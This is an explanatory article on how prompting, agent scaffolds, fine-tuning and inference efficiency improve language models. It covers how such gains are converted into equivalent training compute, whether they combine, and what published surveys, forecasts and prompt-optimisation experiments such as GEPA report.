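# Software gains from prompting, agent scaffolds, fine-tuning and inference efficiency, and how they combine with better training

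## The four kinds of software gain and the units they are measured in

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses billions of numbers, called weights, to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers set the weights by training the model. Pre-training comes first and uses a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning is any training after that. It uses either examples of the behaviour the developers want or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

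Bigger training runs on more chips usually produce better models, but an AI system can also improve on the chips its owner already has, in four main ways. A user can write a better prompt, which is the text that goes into the model, including instructions and worked examples. A programmer can write a better scaffold, often called a harness, which is the program around the model that supplies its context and tools and controls retries and stopping. A developer can fine-tune the model's weights on a small budget. An engineer can improve inference, the running of the finished model, so that the same output costs less or arrives sooner. Better pre-training methods are also software, and the other gains all build on the model that pre-training produces.

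People who work on scaffolds tend to report gains in percentage points on a test, those who work on training in multiples of computing power, and those who work on inference in dollars per million tokens. These figures can't be added directly because their units differ.

### One bug, from request to fix

Suppose a website lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty. This example comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing AI agents. A developer asks a coding agent, which is a model inside a scaffold, to fix the bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

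The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions for the particular model, definitions of the tools the model may call, a note on file permissions, the current folder and finally the developer's request. Software converts this text into tokens, and the inference machinery uses the model's weights to produce new tokens from them one at a time. The model outputs either a message to the developer or a tool call, such as a command to print the login code. After a tool call, the scaffold executes the command, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message, but the output that matters is usually the edited code.

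The scaffold resends the whole conversation every round, so without prompt caching the computation would grow with the square of the conversation's length. Caching reuses earlier work on any opening stretch of the prompt that has stayed exactly the same. The scaffold therefore has to keep that opening unchanged, and an early version of Codex lost some of the benefit because it listed certain tools in an inconsistent order. The scaffold also has to keep the conversation inside the context window, the maximum number of tokens in one call, which Codex does by replacing a long history with a shorter version. Caching affects only how much computation the fix takes, but shortening the history can change whether the fix succeeds, because it changes what the model has to work with.

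Tests then determine whether the bug is fixed. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, counts a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Anthropic points out that the score reflects both the model and the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst results, among models that appear on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with at least two scaffolds.

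### What each change costs

A new prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It takes someone's time to write and uses more tokens if it is longer than the old one. A new scaffold takes programming time and sometimes a great deal of inference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scaffold that explores a tree of possible solutions eight levels deep, with five branches at each level and two model calls per branch. This scaffold uses 80 times as much inference as asking the model once.

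Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is done once and every later call benefits. In the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, it typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, reports a similarly small share. It puts the full cost at about €500,000 for 250,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Pre-training took about 235,000 of those hours, and the final post-training stages, which include fine-tuning, took about 4,000.

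Fine-tuning does not always take such a small budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how to split a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes. The same number of arithmetic operations also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because chips run further below their peak speed. When converting computation into dollars, Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that chips run at 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning.

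Pre-training is the largest expense, at least per run. Under the usual approximation, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also uses, training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, and inference takes about 2 × N operations per token. Inference therefore uses more compute than training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on. Popular models go well past that point. Epoch AI notes that a model's lifetime inference often costs far more than its training because so many people run the same model.

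### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a coding test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert both into training compute, the computation that goes into training a model. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a plain model with training compute C. Its developers should have spent C as well as possible, so that no smaller run would have done as well.
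2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to match the enhanced one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

On a hypothetical benchmark, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points. A model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 54% with a better one. The 14 extra points are 0.7 times the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. The better prompt therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5, meaning that a developer without it would need about five times as much training compute to reach the same score.

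The third step is the weak one, because hardly anyone trains the larger model. If a small model with the enhancement beats a published larger one without it, the ratio of their training compute gives a lower bound on the gain. Otherwise the researcher has to draw a curve through a few known models and read C′ off it, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's slope. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute added only 7 points on the invented benchmark. The same prompt, still adding 14 points, would now have a gain of 100. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean a strong enhancement or a test on which scale barely helps.

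Measuring gains in equivalent training compute can stop making sense for agents. A model without a scaffold cannot run code, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match a model with one. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with nearly everything, while many enhancements help with only one kind of task.

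The factor also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore writes the gain as a function f(C), where the better method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the older method achieves with C. Epoch AI reports the paper's finding that replacing an older network design (the LSTM) with a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A statement that Transformers are "26 times more efficient" is incomplete without the amount of compute at which the gain was measured.

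Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a lab trains with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, using methods that need a third of the compute required in a reference year, its effective compute is 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> relative to that year. On a chart of ability against the logarithm of compute, better methods shift the curve to the left. A single multiplier can describe this shift only if the old and new curves are parallel. The curves for the LSTM and the Transformer are not, so the multiplier between them depends on the amount of compute.

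### Training compute and cost per token are different currencies

A fivefold gain in training efficiency and a fivefold fall in the cost per token have different effects. The gain in training efficiency lets a developer build a more able model for the same money, or the same model for less, but the benefit comes only once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls inference a variable cost, meaning that adding users doesn't lower the cost per user as it does for training. Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of every use, but they raise ability only if someone spends the savings on longer reasoning or more attempts.

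Extra tokens at inference can substitute for training compute at a rough exchange rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of top models on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. The post gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Depending on which figure is used, a tenfold fall in the cost per token, all spent on extra tokens, would be equivalent to roughly five to seven times the training compute. This estimate comes from one benchmark and holds only over a limited range, because scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens.

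The cost per token also differs from the cost of a finished task. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models at a score of roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. The older model used about 43 million output tokens and the newer one about 5 million, but the total cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens cost more.

### What it can mean for gains to multiply

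People who say that software gains multiply may mean that the compute factors multiply. An enhancement worth 5 times the training compute and another worth 4 times would then be worth 20 times together. On the invented benchmark, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the two enhancements would add 14 and 12 points separately and 26 together, so multiplying the compute factors is the same as adding the points. Davidson and colleagues suspected that enhancements for the same task would fall well short of the product, but they couldn't check because too few studies had measured enhancements both alone and together.

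The claim may instead be that the odds multiply. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% success rate means odds of 1 and a 90% rate means odds of 9. The logarithm of the odds is the logit, and adding on the logit scale means multiplying odds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, writes a coding agent's chance of resolving a task in this form. Leaving out a constant,

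logit(chance of success) = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty.

The pair term is the part of a particular model and scaffold's combined effect that their separate effects don't predict. If it is zero, a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every model.

The speaker may instead mean that one improvement makes another more effective, which is a stronger claim. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small ones. This would be a positive pair term in Bulut's equation.

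One of these claims can be true and another false for the same four measurements. Suppose a system fixes half the bugs it is given, a scaffold adds 1 logit (multiplying the odds of success by 2.72), a prompt adds 0.5 logits (multiplying them by 1.65), and the two don't interact in logits. The scaffold alone raises the success rate to 73.1%, the prompt alone to 62.2%, and both together to 81.8%. Someone who adds the percentage-point gains, 23.1 and 12.2, expects 85.3% and concludes that the two improvements overlap. The table repeats the calculation for other starting success rates.

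| Start | +1 logit | +0.5 logit | Both, in fact | Expected from adding points | Expected from multiplying success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 15.5% | 33.2% | 28.7% | 35.9% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 62.2% | 81.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 93.7% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

From a 10% success rate, the same two improvements seem to reinforce each other if one adds percentage points, and to overlap if one multiplies success rates. From 90%, there is so little room for improvement that multiplying success rates gives slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. Counting failures instead of successes changes the conclusion again. From 50%, the scaffold cuts failures to 54% of their original number and the prompt cuts them to 76%. Multiplying these gives an expected failure rate of 20.3%, but the actual rate is 18.2%, so the combination looks better than the separate gains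 would suggest.

Compute-equivalent gains have the same problem, because they depend on the assumed curve relating compute to score. On the invented benchmark, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. In the 50% case, the scaffold's 23.1 points are then equivalent to multiplying compute by 14, and the prompt's 12.2 points to multiplying it by 4. The 31.8 points from both are equivalent to a factor of 39, well short of the product of the separate factors, 59. If each tenfold increase instead adds 1 logit, the same bug fixes give factors of 10, 3.2 and 32, and the first two multiply exactly to the third.

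Statisticians have long known that whether two treatments interact depends on the scale used. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a separate test for each scale. If p₀₀ is the success rate with neither treatment, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with each alone, and p₁₁ the rate with both, the treatments don't interact on the additive scale when p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 0. On the ratio scale the condition is p₁₁p₀₀ = p₁₀p₀₁, and the odds scale uses the same equation with odds in place of rates. If both treatments have an effect, data that pass one of these tests will generally fail the others.

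*Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, argues that the right scale depends on the decision. In its simulated example, a mentoring programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site staff, because that prevents more resignations per hundred people. If the company expects the high on-site resignation rate to pass, the effect in logits, which is larger among remote staff, is the better guide. Similarly, a firm with a thousand bugs to fix cares about percentage points, while a forecaster who wants to apply an effect to a stronger model needs a scale on which the effect stays the same.

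For coding agents, adding points seems to be a poor choice for that second purpose. Bulut predicted the scores of 36 leaderboard entries from other runs of the same model and the same scaffold, without any run of the two together. Adding effects in raw percentages missed by 13.7 points on average, and the logit model missed by 7.4. (Taking the average of the same model's other runs missed by 7.2, so this counts against adding points more than it counts for logits.)

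Some interactions can't be removed by changing the scale. If a scaffold raises one model's success rate and lowers another's, its effects on the two models will still differ under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores.

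## Estimates that convert published results into training compute

The usual starting point is a survey that Davidson and colleagues published in December 2023. For each technique, they used one published paper instead of running experiments, compared scores with and without the technique, and converted the difference into an equivalent multiple of training compute, called the compute-equivalent gain.

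The techniques can be sorted into five groups: prompting, scaffolding, tools, solution choice and data. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a browser or a calculator. Solution-choice enhancements have the model write several answers and then pick one. Data enhancements improve the examples used in fine-tuning. The groups overlap because many scaffolds also generate and compare several answers.

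| Technique | Group | Gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | Tools | over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | over 26 on one test suite; about 2 on others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
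| Chain of thought: prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | over 9 on many tests | 0 | 10 |
| LATS: a scaffold that searches a tree of solutions | Scaffolding | over 10 on short programming problems | 0 | about 80 |
| Verification: a second model rates 100 answers | Solution choice | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process supervision: a better-trained verifier | Solution choice | about 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
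| AlphaCode: six additions to a coding system | Solution choice | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2 |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Data | about 5 on general science tests; over 67 on harder maths | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning to follow instructions | Data | over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the gains are equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and Minerva is the largest exception at 10%. These percentages cover only computation, not the labour of writing software and labelling data.

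### Two conversions, step by step

The verification result comes from a 2021 experiment at OpenAI with GPT-3 models and school mathematics problems. The researchers had a model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 100 times, then fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the verifier, to predict which attempts were correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

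A model with about 6 billion weights plus a verifier outperformed a model with 175 billion weights that had only ordinary fine-tuning. Both were pre-trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes, which Davidson and colleagues put at 26. (Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29; 26 is the ratio for a 6.7-billion-weight model.) The gain is above 26 because the small model did better. But writing and rating 100 solutions takes 200 times as much inference compute as writing one, so the small model with its verifier uses seven or eight times as much compute per question as the large model uses for a single answer.

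Process supervision trains the verifier to predict people's judgements of each step in a solution. The older method, outcome supervision, counts a training solution as correct if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is wrong. Switching to process supervision raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 points.

No larger model had exactly the improved score, so the conversion requires an assumption about how scores rise with compute. With outcome supervision, a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, this 20-point difference corresponds to a factor of 200, and the eight-point improvement corresponds to a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

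The line runs through only two data points, and small errors in the measured improvement change the estimated gain considerably. An improvement of 6 points would have given a gain of 5, and one of 10 points a gain of 14. The 0.001% figure also understates the resources needed, because the researchers relied on 800,000 judgements of individual steps, which at five seconds each comes to more than 1,100 hours of human work.

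### What the survey contains on stacking

Google's Minerva combined two techniques. Its developers fine-tuned PaLM, an earlier Google model, on scientific text that kept its mathematical notation intact. They then added majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains on four tests by fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores:

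| Test | Gain from fine-tuning alone | Gain with voting added | Factor added by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses (university problems) | 67 | 2,400 | about 36 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

The estimated gain from voting is a factor of 700 on competition problems and 1.2 on word problems. A gap that large is hard to believe, and it probably arises because plain PaLM improved so slowly with size on MATH that every extra point converts into an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high. A firmer result is that Minerva with 8 billion weights beat plain PaLM with 540 billion on the two harder tests, which puts the gain from fine-tuning there above 67. The survey has no figure for voting without fine-tuning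 on these tests, so the table can't show whether the two gains multiply.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, gives a sequence of additions to one model. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the version with a billion weights went through these solve rates:

| Added so far | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% |
| An extra word-prediction exercise in fine-tuning | 6.6% |
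| Tempering (an adjustment to the model's output probabilities in training) | 7.7% |
| Problem tags and difficulty ratings | 6.8% |
| Labels marking solutions as right or wrong | 10.6% |
| A training rule that favours solutions the model already finds likely | 12.4% |
| Grouping candidates by behaviour before choosing | 12.2% |

Three of the six steps lowered the score, two of them by so little that it may be noise. The table doesn't show the separate value of each addition, because each was tested only on top of the earlier ones. Tags and ratings might have helped in a different order. The gain of about 6 is for all six additions together. With them, a 300-million-weight model solved 7.5% of problems, slightly more than the billion-weight model solved with none.

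The largest estimate is for InstructGPT, and it has the weakest basis. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that human judges would prefer. Judged by those preferences, the first stage beat a 30-fold increase in model size, and the second beat a further 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied these lower bounds to get 3,900. (In a footnote to the same passage, they multiply 4 by 130 to get 520.) The largest model had only about 130 times as many weights as the smallest (175 billion against 1.3 billion), so no comparison could have shown a gain of 3,900 directly. Multiplying the bounds assumes that the scaling curve stays the same from one stage to the next, which is one of the things a study of how gains combine would need to test. The second stage also optimised for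 human preference, the same measure used to estimate the gain, and InstructGPT did not improve on many ordinary language tests.

Combined techniques had the highest gains in the survey, but Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in that pattern. They expected the combined gain to be smaller than the product of the separate gains, mainly because such products soon become implausibly large. Multiplying the table's figures for few-shot prompting, chain of thought and verification gives a gain of about 6,000 times. By the survey's compute estimates, GPT-3 with those three techniques would then match a model trained with about 90 times GPT-4's compute.

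### Where the conversion misleads

The estimate for chain of thought depends heavily on the models used for comparison. On two sets of mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-weight version of PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights did, which gives a gain of about 9. But Google trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, or 98 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 1.4 for the largest, so the largest was trained on too little text to make good use of its size. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer Anthropic models on eight tests, and seven gave gains between 1.2 and 2. Those tests also involved less mathematics, which probably accounts for some of the drop. Minerva's figures have the same weakness because they also use PaLM's scaling curve.

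On the eighth test, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, chain of thought added more than 10 points to the 175-billion-weight model's score, but the conversion gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought was harmful. The conversion failed because, without chain of thought, that model did worse than one with 52 billion weights, so the fitted curve sloped downwards.

Even the meaning of "trained as well as possible" depends on whether the compute total includes sampling many answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* counts both training and sampling, and finds that smaller models trained on far more text than in the standard recipe do better for the same total compute. They still did better after fine-tuning on three question-answering tests, although fine-tuning weakened the effect. A gain measured against the standard recipe may therefore be smaller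 when measured against a baseline trained for heavy sampling.

Estimates are also ambiguous when the gain changes with model size. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute the plain model would need to match the improved one, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures how much less compute the better method needs to match the plain one. The two answers agree only if the gain is the same at every size. How the gain changes with size can also depend on how success is counted. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* took chess models trained with 11 different pre-training budgets and fine-tuned them on the winning moves alone. This improved first-attempt results at every size, but the benefit shrank in the larger models when one success in 16 attempts was enough.

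Selection pushes the estimates upwards. Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it works, and they are more likely to include a larger plain model in the comparison when the technique beats it. Davidson and colleagues then kept the highest gain from the valid comparisons on each benchmark, unless they had a specific reason to reject it. Gains can be much smaller on other tests. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on factual questions and over 7 on question answering, but on translation it was 1, which means no improvement. A system that looks up similar text while predicting the next word had a gain of 43 on one collection of text and almost none on two others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes these results sound much more general than they are by summarising the survey as showing improvements equivalent to using about five times the pre-training resources.

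The survey covers almost no agents, because a plain model can't attempt most of what they do, such as running a chemistry experiment or playing Minecraft. It does give an estimate for LATS, which was tested on short programming problems that a plain model can also attempt.

### From single gains to a yearly rate

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to use the survey to estimate a rate of progress. Working with SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, they wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. They dated each technique and reduced its gain to a guess for an "average task". Within each group they multiplied the gains together, first raising each new technique's gain to a power between 0 and 1 that depended on how much the technique seemed to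 overlap with earlier ones.

To combine the five groups, they sorted the group totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and calculated

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

With M = 1 the groups multiply fully, and with M = 0 only the largest counts. The forecast uses 0.6, a value chosen mostly by judgement. The last group totals in its table are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With these totals, the formula gives a total gain of about 46,000 when M is 0.6, compared with 1,200 at 0.3, 2.4 million at 0.8 and 860 million at 1. The yearly trend also depends on M. It is a factor of 10 a year at 0.6, and ranges from 4 to 40 for values between 0.3 and 0.8. The forecast is therefore not evidence of how well the techniques combine, because M, which sets how well they combine, is an assumption.

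One example made the researchers more optimistic that gains from different techniques multiply when combined. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they estimated that ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, was equivalent to 4 times as much training compute, and LATS to 400 times as much. Their estimate for the two together was 1,848 times, above the 1,600 expected if the gains multiplied fully. At their conversion rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, these gains correspond to 9 points for ReAct, 39 for LATS and 49 for both.

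The agreement looks like an artefact. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the 39 points are the gap between LATS, which scored 71, and ReAct, which scored 32. ReAct's 9-point gain implies that the plain model scored about 23, which is 48 points below LATS. The figures seem to describe a single improvement in two steps, from 23 to 32 and then to 71. Multiplying the gains from the two steps always gives roughly the total gain, whether or not the scaffolds reinforce each other.

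In the forecast, Lifland and colleagues also estimate a gain of 1.7 from majority voting on GSM8k, based on the scores of two Google models. Minerva's fine-tuning had a gain of 5 on that test. If the two gains multiplied fully, combining the methods would give 8.5, but the combination reached 6. This comparison is rough because it mixes models and uses rounded figures, but it suggests that the gains overlap.

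Lifland and colleagues recommended that future work mostly track raw performance, because compute-equivalent gains are so hard to interpret. They also corrected the survey's inference figure for LATS from 80 times that of a single answer to about 168 times, which the developers of LATS confirmed. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland later estimated all software progress together at about 6.3 times a year. That is less than the forecast's central figure for post-training techniques alone, although the forecast was meant to hold the underlying model fixed.

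An even less formal but more influential estimate appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. A footnote estimates that frontier training compute grew 4.2 times a year from 2018 to 2024, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 a year, and that post-training enhancements added a factor of 3. The three factors multiply to about 35 a year. The policy cites sources for the first two and labels the third an "informal estimate".

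The footnote was used in setting one of the policy's thresholds for dangerous capability. The threshold was two years of average progress within one year, or about 35 squared, rounded to 1,000. Without the factor of 3, it would have been about 140. Elsewhere the policy measures improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds in months of calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still did so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also applies the factor of 3 on top of its estimate that pre-training increases effective compute by over 10 times a year. Epoch AI lists the factor of 3 but notes that no reasoning was given for it, and says that companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

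### Reasoning models and retrieval

Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the conversion to a newer technique in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. Reasoning models receive extra training that lets them work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On the science questions of GPQA-diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

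Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet can divide the gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. This assumes that the newer model is just the older one with reasoning training. On that assumption, the two contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the share credited to training includes some gain from extra inference. No one gave the older model the same thinking budget without the training, which would be needed to measure how much each depends on the other.

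Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, including one that tests guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. These gains are broader than most of those in the 2023 survey, though benchmarks over-represent tasks with easily checked answers, where reasoning training works best.

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) makes the conversion more reliable by fitting a separate curve to its own pre-trained models for each subject area of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In its experiments, a model can look up passages in pre-training data while answering. When a second program ranked the passages, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, improved as much as it would have with 3.56 times the pre-training compute. All the methods together, which include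 sampling several answers and taking the most common, were equivalent to at least 11 times the compute. The methods added to ranked look-up therefore contributed a further factor of about 3, so the gains seem to combine to some extent. Look-up and voting both helped most in science and technical subjects, while ranking helped more in the humanities and social sciences.

### Techniques that current models already include

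By 2026, some of the techniques in the 2023 table are part of the baseline against which new techniques are measured. Instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences were already standard when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Models have since been trained to reason step by step, which previously took prompting, so multiplying a reasoning model's training compute by the old gain for chain of thought would count much the same improvement twice. Frontier models now also offer a thinking budget as a setting. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, measured the gain from each increase in that budget. Going from medium to high added 0.26 logits on logical reasoning but only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial tasks. For GPT-5.4 Pro, going from high to the top setting added 0.012 logits, well within the margin of error.

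Tools and answer selection are now common in published scores too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that companies' own coding scores are 2–4% higher than the best open-source results with same-generation models. It attributes the difference to prompt design, extra compute and choosing among candidate solutions. *From Harm to Help* (2025), which tests ways of using worked examples with reasoning models, treats majority voting as a strong baseline that uses extra compute efficiently to raise accuracy when the number of samples is small.

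The conversion to training compute works worst for scaffolds, which keep changing after a model's release. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), companies' safety frameworks test models with strong scaffolds, but their triggers for a new assessment are mostly training events, such as a finished post-training run or a jump in effective compute. The frameworks treat gains from scaffolds as an open problem.

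## Experiments that change only the prompt

Prompting is the easiest kind of software gain to test, because a researcher can keep the model and the questions fixed and change only the surrounding text. But it is hard to measure how much a prompt adds, and harder to tell whether it adds less to a better-trained model.

### Solved examples and written steps

A few-shot prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the real question, and the model tends to continue their pattern. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) used a version of this for programming in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. One task is to write a function that converts nanoseconds "to a time in fixed format". That description doesn't specify the format, but the example shows it by giving 01:15:23+01:00 as the expected output for the inputs 4523 and 3600.

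Solved examples in a prompt sometimes teach the model little more than the answer format. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, put five solved examples before questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Accuracy rose by 21.7 points when only answers in the required format counted, and by 1.4 points when correct answers in other formats counted too.

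Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt can contain worked solutions to imitate, or just the sentence "Let's think step by step". The usual explanation for why this helps is that a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out steps lets it do more computation before it answers. Each intermediate result also becomes text that the model can use in the next step. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then add the two results.

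The exact wording of a reasoning prompt seems to matter little. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared five prompts that call for reasoning. One asked for a plan first, another told the model to reason as a reliability engineer, and a third had it invent and solve similar questions. The five prompts raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points on ten multiple-choice tests, across eight models running without built-in reasoning, with no significant differences among the prompts. Repeating the question, which adds text but no reasoning, didn't help. These results fit the idea that all five prompts work by getting the model to write steps, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

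### GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser

People wrote the prompts in those experiments by hand. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, have a language model revise prompts on the basis of its own failures. GEPA needs a starting prompt, a set of training tasks, a way to score answers and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. The procedure goes as follows:

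1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on every selection task.
2. Pick a prompt to revise. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one selection task, drops those that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, and draws one at random, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks.
3. Run that prompt on a few feedback tasks and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as compiler errors.
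4. Give all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The second step matters a good deal. On four tasks, always revising the current best prompt gained 6.1 points on average, while GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise gained 12.4. A search that revises only the best prompt tends to stop improving after it finds one good strategy.

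One system in the experiments answers HotpotQA questions by searching for documents twice. Its prompt for the second search began as a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. One piece of advice was to name the larger region in the second search, because the first search often finds a document about a small place when the question is about the region around it.

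Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
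| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

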